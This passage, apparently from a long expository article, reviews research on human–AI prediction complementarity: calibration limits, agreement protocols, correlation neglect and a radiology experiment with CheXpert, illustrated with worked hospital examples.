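| 1 | 80% | 40% | 0 | 1 |
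| 1 | 40% | 80% | 0 | 1 |

At hospital A, the doctor gives five patients an 80% chance of bleeding, and four of them bleed. The doctor gives the other five a 40% chance, and two of them bleed. The doctor is therefore calibrated, and is right about seven of the ten patients, the four in the first group who bled and the three in the second who did not. The model has the same record.

They disagree about two patients. In both cases one member gives 80% and the other 40%, and the one giving 80% is more confident because 80% is further from 50%. A pair that follows the more confident member therefore predicts two bleeds that never happen, and is right about only six patients. Averaging gives 60%, so it makes the same two errors. Predicting "no bleed" on every disagreement would get eight patients right, more than either member alone.

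The staff could not find that rule from the probabilities alone. At hospital B, the doctor and the model give the same probabilities as at hospital A, and again both are calibrated and 70% accurate. But both disputed patients bleed there, so following the more confident member gets eight patients right, while predicting "no bleed" on disagreements gets six. To find out which rule works better at their hospital, the staff need joint data, which are records of what both members predicted and what then happened.

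Calibration doesn't show whom to trust because it is an average over all the patients to whom the doctor gives an 80% chance of bleeding. At hospital A, four of every five such patients bleed, and the model gives 40% only to the one who doesn't. The doctor's 80% is correct for the five together, but when the doctor gives 80% and the model gives 40%, the right figure is 0%.

### The theorem and its proof

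Peng and colleagues consider any fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes or a no. They call the rule *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member in every possible set of cases for which the members are calibrated. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. They call the rule *non-collaborative* if it always gives the same member's answer, except possibly when another member is certain, with a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. (If the favoured member gives exactly 50%, the rule can answer yes or no, but it must always give the same answer.) They prove that every reliable rule is non-collaborative.

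To prove it, they take a rule that does not always follow the same member and construct cases on which it does worse than everyone. Following the more confident member is such a rule. It goes against the model when the doctor gives 80% and the model 40%, so the construction starts from those two numbers. Imagine 17 patients of three kinds:

- Three do not bleed.
- Twelve bleed. The model recognizes them with certainty, but the doctor can't tell them from the three who don't bleed.
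- Two bleed. The doctor recognizes them with certainty, but the model can't tell them from the three who don't bleed.

The doctor gives 15 patients an 80% chance of bleeding, and 12 of them bleed. The model gives five patients a 40% chance, and two of them bleed. Each gives the remaining patients a 100% chance, and all of those bleed, so both are calibrated. The rule follows the doctor's 80% for the three patients who do not bleed, so it makes the same three mistakes as the doctor and gets 14 patients right. The model gets 15 right because it predicts "no bleed" for its five uncertain patients and is wrong only about the two who bleed.

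If the doctor and the model swap roles for another 17 patients, the rule ties with the model and loses to the doctor. Over all 34 patients, the rule gets 28 right, and the doctor and the model each get 29.

The same method works for other rules and for more than two members. If a rule does not always follow a given member, it differs from that member on some combination of probabilities. Peng and colleagues choose outcomes that make the rule wrong there, then add enough recognizable cases to keep every member calibrated. They do this once per member and combine the results. The method fails only for a rule that always follows one particular member. Probabilities of exactly 50% need a short additional argument.

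### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often averaging or following the more confident member does badly in real clinics. Such a rule may work well in most of them, but a hospital can't tell whether it will work well there just from knowing that its doctors and its model are calibrated.

The result also depends on scoring yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities. At hospital A, averaging lowers accuracy from 70% to 60% but slightly improves squared error, from 0.20 to 0.192. Peng and colleagues note that averaging is always reliable under squared error. The squared error of an average is never more than the average of the two squared errors, so it can't exceed the larger one. A hospital that needs a good probability can therefore average with little risk, but this guarantee doesn't cover decisions to admit or discharge.

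The exception for certainty is narrow. Suppose a calibrated doctor gives each of 100 patients a 95% chance of bleeding, and five do not bleed. If the model predicts "no bleed" for exactly those five, all of the doctor's overrides will be wrong. This can't happen if the doctor gives 100%, because then every patient in the group bleeds. One safe arrangement is therefore to let one member decide everything and have the other step in only when certain. In the 2025 version of the paper, Peng and colleagues give the example of automated systems that make line calls in tennis or offside calls in football when the algorithm is certain. Meehl's friend, who overrides the formula only for a broken leg, comes close to this arrangement.

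Peng and colleagues identify two features that let other methods of combining predictions succeed. The first is that the members make errors independently. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. A doctor and a model that read the same blood tests may share mistakes, so nobody can guarantee that their errors are independent. The second feature is that the method learns how the members behave together. With enough joint data on the doctor and the model, a hospital can learn when each tends to be right. It might then decide which cases to send to the doctor, or find groups of patients for whom the doctor's judgement adds something. It can also correct the probabilities themselves, so that one member's probability is calibrated given the other's prediction.

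### Confidence that fits the person's own

Doctors usually develop a feel for when to trust a model rather than follow an explicit rule. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) ask what properties the model's confidence needs for that feel to lead to good decisions. They assume that a sensible person's decisions are monotone, meaning that a doctor who would treat a patient when both the doctor and the model put the chance of benefit at 70% would also treat if both put it at 80%. They prove that in infinitely many situations, every monotone policy is worse than the best policy, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the true probability of the outcome.

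Hospital A is one of these situations if a missed bleed does nine times the harm of a needless admission. Two of the four patients to whom both members give 40% bleed, so the hospital should admit all four. When one member gives 80% and the other 40%, nobody bleeds, so the hospital should send those patients home. The best policy is therefore to admit patients with two low probabilities but discharge those with one low and one high, which causes 2 units of harm from two needless admissions. A doctor with monotone trust who admits the patients at 40% and 40% has to admit everyone else, which causes 4 units. Admitting only the patients at 80% and 80% would miss two bleeds and cause 18 units.

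The model's confidence is **aligned** with the person's if the outcome is never less likely when one confidence is higher and the other is no lower. Hospital A violates this. Among patients to whom the model gives a 40% probability, 50% bleed when the doctor's probability is also 40%, but none bleed when it is 80%. With perfect alignment, some monotone policy is optimal. Otherwise, the best monotone policy falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the size of the violations.

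Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that a hospital can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which means making the model calibrated within each of several groups. Here, each group is the set of patients to whom the doctor assigns the same level of confidence. Among the patients whom the doctor puts at 80%, hospital A would change the model's 80% to 100% and its 40% to 0%. Among those whom the doctor puts at 40%, it would change the model's 80% to 0% and its 40% to 50%. Following the new numbers gets eight of the ten patients right. But the model now needs the doctor's confidence as an input, and the hospital needs records of past cases at every level of the doctor's confidence.

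To look for signs of this in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States. The people judged the period of a painting, whether a comment was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's confidence. On all four tasks, people raised their confidence more when the AI's was higher, as expected under the assumption of monotone trust. Alignment was best on the city task, the only one where people with the AI did better than the AI alone.

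The comparison covers only four tasks, and its details fit the theory less well. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Alignment was worst in the income task, yet people with the AI scored 79.9% there, almost the same as the AI alone at 80.0%. In the painting task, where the average alignment violation was about a twentieth as large, people with the AI scored 82.0% and the AI alone scored 86.7%. A simpler explanation for these gaps is that the AI was 14 points better than unaided people at dating paintings but less than three points better at judging incomes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also urge caution about the comparison, because it does not vary alignment within a task.

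### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) did vary it in a later experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones, and the computer picked a card at random from the whole pile. The player guessed its colour and stated a probability that it was red. After seeing the AI's probability, the player could revise both answers. A correct final guess won a point, a wrong one lost a point, and each point was worth a bonus of 12 pence.

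The experimenters ensured that the AI was calibrated by giving each player two piles for every probability it displayed, one with more red cards than that probability implied and one with fewer by the same number. They changed the alignment by choosing which 21 cards to show. The last column of the table gives the largest violation they measured, which is the largest drop in the chance of red when neither the player's confidence nor the AI's had fallen.

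| Group | Players | Cards shown | AI's probability | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 99 | a random sample | original | 0.06 |
| Revealing | 100 | extra red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's figure, extra black when it was less red | original | 0.10 |
| Misleading | 102 | the reverse | original | 0.20 |
| Misleading, recalibrated | 100 | as in the misleading group | adjusted to the player's confidence | 0.12 |

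The other 302 people played with misleading cards to provide the data for the recalibration.

The main measure was how often players' final bet was on the pile's majority colour. When their initial guess was wrong by this standard, players in the unbiased and revealing groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the misleading group. Recalibrating the AI for players with misleading cards improved the main measure by only about two points, whether the initial guess was wrong or right. The evidence for that gain was strong only when the initial guess was right.

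The two-point gain is the better estimate of how much alignment can help, because players in the two misleading groups saw the same kinds of cards and only the AI's numbers differed. In the 15-point comparison, the players' own evidence differed as well. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez allowed for this by comparing only rounds that began with equally good guesses, but a player with misleading cards may still have more reason to stick to a wrong answer. The theoretical limit on monotone policies doesn't explain the 15-point difference, because the best accuracy such a policy could reach was nearly the same in all groups. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit from finer recalibration or more data.

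Alignment may also help by making a good policy easier to learn, as *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) argues. The card game had 12 possible AI probabilities, and the analysis sorted the players' confidence into four levels. Without alignment, a player might have to learn the right guess separately for each of the 48 combinations, in only 24 rounds. With perfect alignment, a player has to learn only four thresholds, one for each confidence level, that the AI's probability must reach before they bet on red.

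Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure regret, the total benefit lost while learning compared with using the best policy from the start. With |*H*| levels of human confidence, |*B*| levels of AI confidence and *T* cases, the regret of any learner can grow at least as fast as √(|*H*| × |*B*| × *T*). Under perfect alignment, their method's regret grows no faster than √(|*H*| × *T* log *T*), however many levels the AI uses. In tests on data from the card game and another study, a learner that assumes perfect alignment can do better than one that doesn't, even when alignment is only approximate. The learner in these tests was an algorithm, so whether people learn faster from an aligned AI is still an open question. The method also requires that the outcome be observed after every decision, whichever way the decision went.

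### Reaching agreement by exchanging probabilities

Recalibration adjusts the model's number once. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) has the doctor and the model go back and forth until they agree. It builds on a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two perfectly rational people start with the same beliefs and then see different evidence, their current probabilities must be equal once those probabilities are common knowledge between them. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that such people can get close to agreement in a limited number of messages. Collina and colleagues obtain essentially the same limit with a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality.

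In their protocol, the model gives a probability for the day's patient. The doctor responds with one that takes the model's into account, the model responds to that with a new one, and they continue until two successive probabilities differ by at most a small amount ε, such as 10 percentage points. Both then receive the outcome and move on to the next patient.

**Conversation calibration** replaces the assumption of rationality. Consider all the conversations in which, at a given round, the model had just said 20% and the doctor replied 70%. The doctor is conversation-calibrated if 70% of those patients bleed, and if the bleeding rate also matches the doctor's number for every other pair of numbers in every round. The model has to meet the corresponding condition when it replies to the doctor. Each has to take account of only the other's last number, not the whole conversation.

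This condition makes predictions more accurate whenever the two disagree. If 70% of those patients bleed, predicting 20% for all of them gives an average squared error of 0.46, while predicting 70% gives 0.21. The improvement of 0.25 is the square of the gap between the two predictions, 0.5². So a reply that differs from the previous prediction by more than ε lowers the squared error by more than ε² on average.

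The limit on conversation length follows from this. Let δ be the share of patients on whom the doctor and the model may fail to agree in time. As long as more than that share is unresolved, each message lowers the average squared error over all patients by at least ε²δ. Squared error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times. After that many messages, they must agree on at least 1 − δ of the patients. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.25, the limit is 1/(0.04 × 0.25) = 100 messages. With ε = δ = 0.1, it is 1,000. Because calibration is only approximate in practice, the limit that is formally guaranteed, given enough past cases, is twice as high.

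No doctor will exchange 100 messages about one patient, but that limit is pessimistic. It falls to about 20 when predictions start with a squared error of 0.20, as they do at hospital A, because they have much less room to improve. Hospital A needs only three messages. The model first gives its usual 80% or 40%. A conversation-calibrated doctor then replies with 100% if both started at 80%, 50% if both started at 40%, and 0% if they started on different numbers. Finally, the model adopts the doctor's figure. Squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the pair gets eight patients right.

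The doctor can give those replies only after learning what happened to earlier patients on whom the two disagreed, so conversation still requires joint data. Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that turns any existing predictor into a conversation-calibrated one, whoever it is paired with, but they only assume that the doctor is conversation-calibrated. Their proof for the algorithm requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) past cases, or about a million for ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.25, ignoring a constant factor. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a hospital with a few thousand records can't rely on the guarantee.

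### Agreement without pooling what each side knows

Two members can agree and still miss something they would have learned by combining their information. Suppose the doctor and the model each see the result of a different fair coin toss, and the outcome occurs exactly when the results differ. Knowing only one result leaves the probability of the outcome at 50%, so both members give 50%. They agree immediately, although they could have predicted the outcome with certainty by sharing their results.

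*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that agreement does pool information if, whenever some rule using both sides' information predicts better than a constant guess, at least one side can also do slightly better than a constant guess with its own information. The coin tosses violate this condition. Rules that add up separate contributions satisfy it, such as the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds points for blood tests and blood pressure. For these rules, the paper gives a protocol that in the long run predicts at least as well as the best weighted sum of the two sides' combined information, even though they exchange only predictions. The model does not need a description of grey skin, as long as the doctor's probability reflects it.

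This result requires each side to be calibrated and also, given the last two numbers exchanged, to predict at least as accurately as any rule of the chosen kind applied to its own information. The exchange is also necessary. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which the best prediction from each side's information is a simple weighted sum, but no way of combining the two finished predictions is as accurate as the best prediction from the pooled information. They point out that Peng and colleagues' theorem covers only rules that combine finished predictions, so it does not apply to a conversation.

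Doctors discuss what to do more often than they discuss exact probabilities. Collina and colleagues' 2024 paper therefore includes a version in which the two sides exchange only recommended actions, such as "admit" or "send home". They agree when each side considers the other's recommendation at most ε worse than its own, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit on messages falls to 1/(εδ), which is 100 when ε and δ are both 0.1.

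However, an action does not show how strongly each side favours it. A doctor may say "admit" whether they are 51% or 95% sure. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which two members hold alternate pieces of a chain of evidence. If they exchange exact probabilities, each message adds one more piece until they have used all the evidence, but if they exchange only actions, every message repeats what the first piece suggested. In a version with three pieces, in a quarter of cases they settle on a different action from the one that all the evidence favours.

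### Are people calibrated enough?

All of these methods need the person's stated confidence to keep a stable meaning. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that working with an AI can change it. The researchers asked 270 people to predict incomes in three stages of 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI that displayed its confidence, then alone again. Some were told after each case whether they were right. The AI acted as an adviser, an equal partner or the decision-maker under a person's supervision.

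In the second stage, people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, and the effect persisted after the AI was gone. (Li and colleagues call this "alignment", but it is not the alignment that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez want.) Feedback reduced the effect. If confidence changes while accuracy stays the same, a person's calibration changes too. Suppose a doctor used to be right 70% of the time when 70% confident, but now says 85% about the same patients because the model is usually very sure. A correction based on the doctor's old numbers will then treat these patients like those the doctor used to put at 85%.

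The drift is not always harmful. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested 300 people who judged whether images showed blasts, a type of immature blood cell. They practised with feedback, then saw an AI's predictions, and finally judged images without feedback. Depending on the group, the AI gave only a category, an overly conservative model's original probabilities, or recalibrated versions of those probabilities. As the title states, a miscalibrated AI improved people's own calibration. Li and colleagues' result suggests a possible reason. If people tend to be overconfident, an overly cautious AI could pull their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. The AI whose probabilities are best for making an immediate decision may therefore not be the best for teaching people to judge their own confidence.

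These experiments test something weaker than conversation calibration, which requires a person's reply to be right given the particular number the AI has just displayed. Shi and colleagues measured conversation calibration directly, but between AI systems. Two agents each saw half the cells of a six-by-six maze and took turns sending messages before choosing the next move. In one set of tests, the agents were small neural networks trained for the task. The researchers distorted the agents' probabilities to make them overconfident and pull them towards the previous speaker's, much as people's confidence drifted towards the AI's in Li and colleagues' study. Performance then got worse from round to round. Correcting each agent's probabilities by its own record recovered only part of the loss, while also taking the previous message into account recovered nearly all of it.

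They then tested four general-purpose language models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4. Only GPT-4.1-mini did better when the models stated their probabilities than when they exchanged only their preferred moves, and the improvement was slight. Shi and colleagues then used 100 mazes to fit a correction based on each stated probability and the previous message. On 30 other mazes, the correction at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds compared with the uncorrected probabilities, and it reduced the conversation calibration error for all four models.

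Some of that gain came from the layout of the mazes, which ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude fix that replaced every preference for "up" or "left" with an even split between "down" and "right" worked about as well as the full correction. For GPT-5, the full correction did slightly better than the crude fix after several rounds, so it seems to have captured something about the conversation.

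A similar correction might work for doctors. A hospital could record how often the predicted outcome occurs when a particular doctor says 70% after the model has said 20%, and adjust the 70% accordingly, rather than expect the doctor to be conversation-calibrated. Shi and colleagues prove, for their chain-of-evidence problem, that this undoes any distortion, provided the person still reports different numbers for different beliefs. The hospital would have to update the correction as the doctor's confidence drifts. And if a doctor notices grey skin but gives the same probability as for a patient with normal colour, the correction cannot distinguish the two patients.

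## Separate knowledge and shared mistakes

A model helps a doctor most when it uses information the doctor lacks, even if other models are more accurate. Suppose 20 patients come to a hospital with possible bleeds. Half have grey skin, and half have an abnormal blood test.

| Skin | Blood test | Patients | Bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | abnormal | 5 | 5 |
| grey | normal | 5 | 3 |
| normal | abnormal | 5 | 2 |
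| normal | normal | 5 | 0 |

The doctor can see the patients' skin but has no blood results. Eight of the ten patients with grey skin bleed, as do two of the other ten, so a calibrated doctor gives the grey patients an 80% chance of bleeding and the others 20%. The hospital can choose between two models. A skin-colour model uses a nurse's note on the patient's skin colour and gives the same 80% or 20%. A blood-test model gives 70% if the test is abnormal and 30% if it is normal.

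The skin-colour model is more accurate on its own, with a squared error of 0.16 compared with 0.21 for the blood-test model, but it gives the doctor no new information. With the blood-test model, a doctor who combined the two facts perfectly would predict 100%, 60%, 40% and 0% for the four groups, reducing their squared error from 0.16 to 0.12.

### The value of a model to an expert

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of information in a source as the amount by which perfect use of it would reduce a person's expected loss, compared with knowing only the overall rate. If *H* is what the person knows and *A* is what the model reports, the value of the model to that person is

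*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)

Half of the 20 patients bleed, so someone who knew only the overall rate would predict 50% for every patient, with a squared error of 0.25. The doctor's own observation lowers that error by 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The doctor and the skin-colour model together also lower it by 0.09, so the model adds nothing. The doctor and the blood-test model together lower it by 0.13, so that model adds 0.04.

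The model's value also depends on the risk at which the doctor admits patients. A doctor who admits patients with a 50% or higher risk of bleeding would admit the grey ones and send the rest home with or without the blood-test model, so the model would be worth nothing. If a missed bleed does nine times the harm of a needless admission, the threshold is 10%. Without the model, the doctor then has to admit everyone, including ten patients who do not bleed. With it, the doctor can safely send home the five who have neither sign, which halves the needless admissions.

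A model can even be more useful to an expert than it is on its own. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, they can identify patients worth treating only by working together.

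*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures this value in real decisions by fitting two predictors to past cases. One predicts the outcome from people's recorded decisions alone, and the other also uses another signal, such as the AI's prediction. Each predictor's probabilities determine which action has the highest expected payoff. If the actions chosen with the extra signal earn a higher payoff, the signal held useful information that people's decisions did not reflect.

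They applied this to an earlier study in which people judged whether videos were genuine or fake. Using the AI's predictions perfectly would have captured about 65% of the value in all the recorded information. Using people's unaided judgements perfectly would have captured about 15%, and using their judgements after they saw the AI's prediction, about 30%. People's answers therefore preserved less than half of the information in the prediction they had seen. Miscalibration cannot explain this loss, because the method reinterprets people's answers before scoring them.

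Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices with one of two models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used only four features that participants could understand. The other also used two features that the experimenters had disguised with meaningless labels, so it provided more information that people lacked. It reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the first model. The gap was wider, 6.9 points against 5.3, when the screen also highlighted where the model's information was new to people. People had to recognize which information was new for the second model to be much more useful than the first.

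### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues prove that the benefit of giving someone a model equals the information it adds minus the harm from misusing it:

reduction in loss = *v*(*A* | *H*) − misuse

For squared error, misuse is the average squared gap between the person's final estimate and the best possible estimate given what the person and the model know. If misuse exceeds the added information, the person does worse with the model than without it.

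The skin-colour model can do this kind of harm. The doctor sees a grey patient and estimates an 80% chance of bleeding, which is odds of 4 to 1. The model also gives 80%. If the doctor treats this as independent evidence and multiplies the odds, the result is 16 to 1, or 94%. But only 80% of grey patients bleed. Doing the same for every patient raises the doctor's squared error from 0.16 to 0.18. The entire 0.02 increase comes from misusing the model, because the model added no information.

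The doctor's mistake is **correlation neglect**, which means treating the model's advice as independent evidence when it is partly based on what the person already knows. The same multiplication causes little error with the blood-test model, because skin colour and the blood test are separate facts. The doctor would make better predictions with this model, even though it is the less accurate of the two. Misuse is then about 0.005, well below the 0.04 of added information, and the doctor's squared error falls to about 0.125.

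To see how the effect changes as models improve, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of equally informative clues about a quantity, such as the length of an operation. The surgeon and the model each have some of these clues. The **information overlap**, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the surgeon also has. A surgeon with correlation neglect knows how many clues each estimate uses but assumes that the two estimates have no clues in common.

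Let *h* be the number of clues the surgeon has, *a* the number the model has, and *p* the weight of what is known about such operations in general, counted in clues. In suitable units, the expected squared errors are

- surgeon alone: 1/(*p* + *h*)
- model alone: 1/(*p* + *a*)
- surgeon with the model: 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

In the last line, 1/*T* would be the error if all the clues were different, and the rest is the extra error caused by overlap.

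Suppose *p* and *h* are both 100, and a weak model has 30 clues, 20 of which the surgeon already has. A surgeon who allowed perfectly for the overlap would reduce squared error by 1.9%. With correlation neglect, misusing the model adds 4.0%, for a net increase of 2.1%, so the surgeon would do better not to see the model even though it is informative.

A weak model helps when the overlap is below one half and hurts when it is above, because each duplicated clue does about as much harm as each new one does good. At higher overlaps, the model must be stronger before its new clues outweigh the double counting. The table shows which arrangement has the lowest error as the model gains clues, again with *p* and *h* at 100.

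| Overlap | Surgeon alone is best | Surgeon with model is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (low) | never | up to 155 clues | above 155 |
| 67% (middling) | up to 67 clues | 67 to 111 | above 111 |
| 85% (high) | up to 100 clues | never | above 100 |

In this example, the boundary between middling and high overlap is 75%. Above that, a model good enough to help a surgeon who double-counts is already better than the surgeon, so complementarity is never possible.

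In all three rows the model alone eventually does best, and Amin and colleagues describe automation as unavoidable if models improve while people's use of them does not. That conclusion depends on the double counting, because a surgeon who combined the information perfectly would always do at least as well as the model alone. The table also holds the overlap fixed while the model improves. Amin and colleagues justify this by supposing that a better model draws more clues from the same pool, and so picks up new and familiar ones in the same proportions. But a model that gained access to a new kind of data could have a different overlap. Amin and colleagues suggest training models to predict what people miss, which would lower the overlap.

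### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

The best evidence that experts double-count comes from a large experiment with chest X-rays. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read cases drawn from 324 patient records at Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image, while radiologists usually also have the patient's clinical history, which includes the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

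Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The experimenters varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the clinical history, both or neither. They used three designs, because each had a weakness that another could check:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each of the four conditions. Nobody saw the same patient twice, so this design could not show how the AI changed a radiologist's view of a particular case.
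- 33 radiologists in Vietnam each read 60 patients four times, once under each condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier predictions.
- 35 radiologists each read 50 patients without the AI and then with it. Memory was not a problem here, but any improvement might have come from taking a second look.

For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers 41,920 assessments of two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Many of these findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of five experienced chest specialists. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. Accuracy here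 therefore means agreement with these specialists, who could share some of the radiologists' mistakes. The main results held under several other ways of setting the standard.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own reached 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy. But seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though their probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts.

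The average hid gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. A perfect reasoner would never lose accuracy by seeing more information, so Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their views:

log odds with AI = *b* × (shift implied by the AI) + *d* × (log odds without AI)

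A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and calculates the shift after allowing for what the X-ray has already shown. In the version that fitted best, the radiologists treated the AI as independent evidence. They gave it about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve (*b* = 0.26) and gave their own reading nearly full weight (*d* = 0.88). *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people underweight AI advice, in an experiment where the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability.

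Giving the AI too little weight would waste some of its value but could not, by itself, make the radiologists' predictions worse. Correlation neglect can, by moving them in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, and for one patient a radiologist estimates a 40% chance and the AI estimates 30%. If the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, 30% looks alarming because it is three times the usual rate, and with the estimated weights the radiologist moves up from 40% to about 50%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same X-ray. If the AI usually gives 50% for images that the radiologist puts at 40%, then 30% is reassuring, and the radiologist should move down.

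Agarwal and colleagues estimated that treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own would point radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' probabilities 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict. In another 25.1%, it would point them in the right direction without going too far, and their probabilities moved 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, it would point them in the right direction but might go too far, and their probabilities moved 3.2 points further away. Weighted by their shares of assessments, these effects nearly cancel.

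The radiologists double-counted evidence they shared with the AI and also gave the AI too little weight, and these two mistakes partly offset each other. In Amin and colleagues' model, a weak AI harms someone who double-counts if the overlap in evidence is above 50%. If that person also gives the AI only 26% of its proper weight, the overlap has to be above 87% for the AI to do harm. So telling radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them to allow for shared evidence, would help in some cases and make the double counting worse in others.

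### Which cases to give to whom

Agarwal and colleagues then used the results to calculate who should read each case, given the AI's prediction. The options were the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 a patient and, based on the radiologists' recommendations, counted a false alarm as half as bad as a miss.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should read 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI alone did better than a radiologist using it when its prediction was confident, and radiologists did better without the AI when its prediction was uncertain, so showing them the prediction was rarely worthwhile. Compared with having radiologists read everything alone, the most accurate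 way to divide the cases would reduce errors and save about $4.90 of a radiologist's time per patient.

The paper concludes that radiologists should "primarily work next to as opposed to with AI". This applies to radiologists who combine information the way those in the study did. If they combined it perfectly, far more cases would go to a radiologist working with the AI. Even then, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone when a miss costs $10,000, because the radiologist's view would not change the decision.

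The policy was also calculated from past readings, not tested in the experiment. Radiologists who knew that the AI had handled the easy cases might read the remaining ones differently. The experiment didn't test whether training or long experience with a tool would reduce the double counting, either. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, but neither their experience nor their unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones, so a hospital could not simply show the predictions to its senior staff.

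### When nobody knows how good the model is

The X-ray study had many cases with known answers, but someone using a general-purpose model for a new task may have none. A language model can predict the results of a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but a scientist has to run the experiments to check the predictions. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg's no-free-lunch theorem rules out most guarantees if we know only that the person and the model are both calibrated. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what else a person must assume to be sure of benefiting from a model.

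The answer depends on **error correlation**, the degree to which person and model err in the same direction on the same cases. In their basic setup, the person and the model each estimate a quantity with normally distributed errors. The person knows how accurate their own estimates are and how they relate to the model's, but not how closely the model's estimates follow the truth. The person looks for a rule that adds some fraction of the model's estimate to their own and lowers squared error in every situation they consider possible. Such a rule exists if and only if

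γ < δ × *u*

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the person's and the model's errors, given the true value. δ is the smallest possible covariance between the model's estimates and the true value. *u* is the share of the variation in the true value that the person's estimates don't explain.

For example, suppose the lengths of an operation have a variance of 100. The surgeon's estimates explain 60% of it, so *u* = 0.4 and the surgeon's squared error is 40. The surgeon assumes that the model's estimates have a covariance of at least 30 with the true lengths, so the limit on shared error is 30 × 0.4 = 12. If the shared error is at most 4, a rule of this kind can guarantee a lower squared error. The largest reduction it can guarantee is (δ*u* − γ)² divided by the variance of the model's estimates. If that variance is 50, the surgeon's squared error falls by at least (12 − 4)²/50,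 or about 1.3, from 40 to 38.7. If the shared error could be as high as 15, no rule of this kind can guarantee a reduction.

The limit is stricter for better experts. For a surgeon whose estimates explained 90% of the variation, the shared error could be no more than 3. But if the errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the condition holds for any surgeon whose estimates are imperfect, as long as the model has a definite positive relation to the truth.

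Equivalently, the model's estimates must have a higher covariance with the truth than with the surgeon's estimates. The surgeon can measure the second covariance without waiting for outcomes, by asking the model about many planned operations and comparing its answers with their own. In the example with a shared error of 4, the model's covariance is 30 with the truth and 22 with the surgeon's estimates, so it meets the condition. A model that agrees too closely with the surgeon would fail, even if it were fairly accurate.

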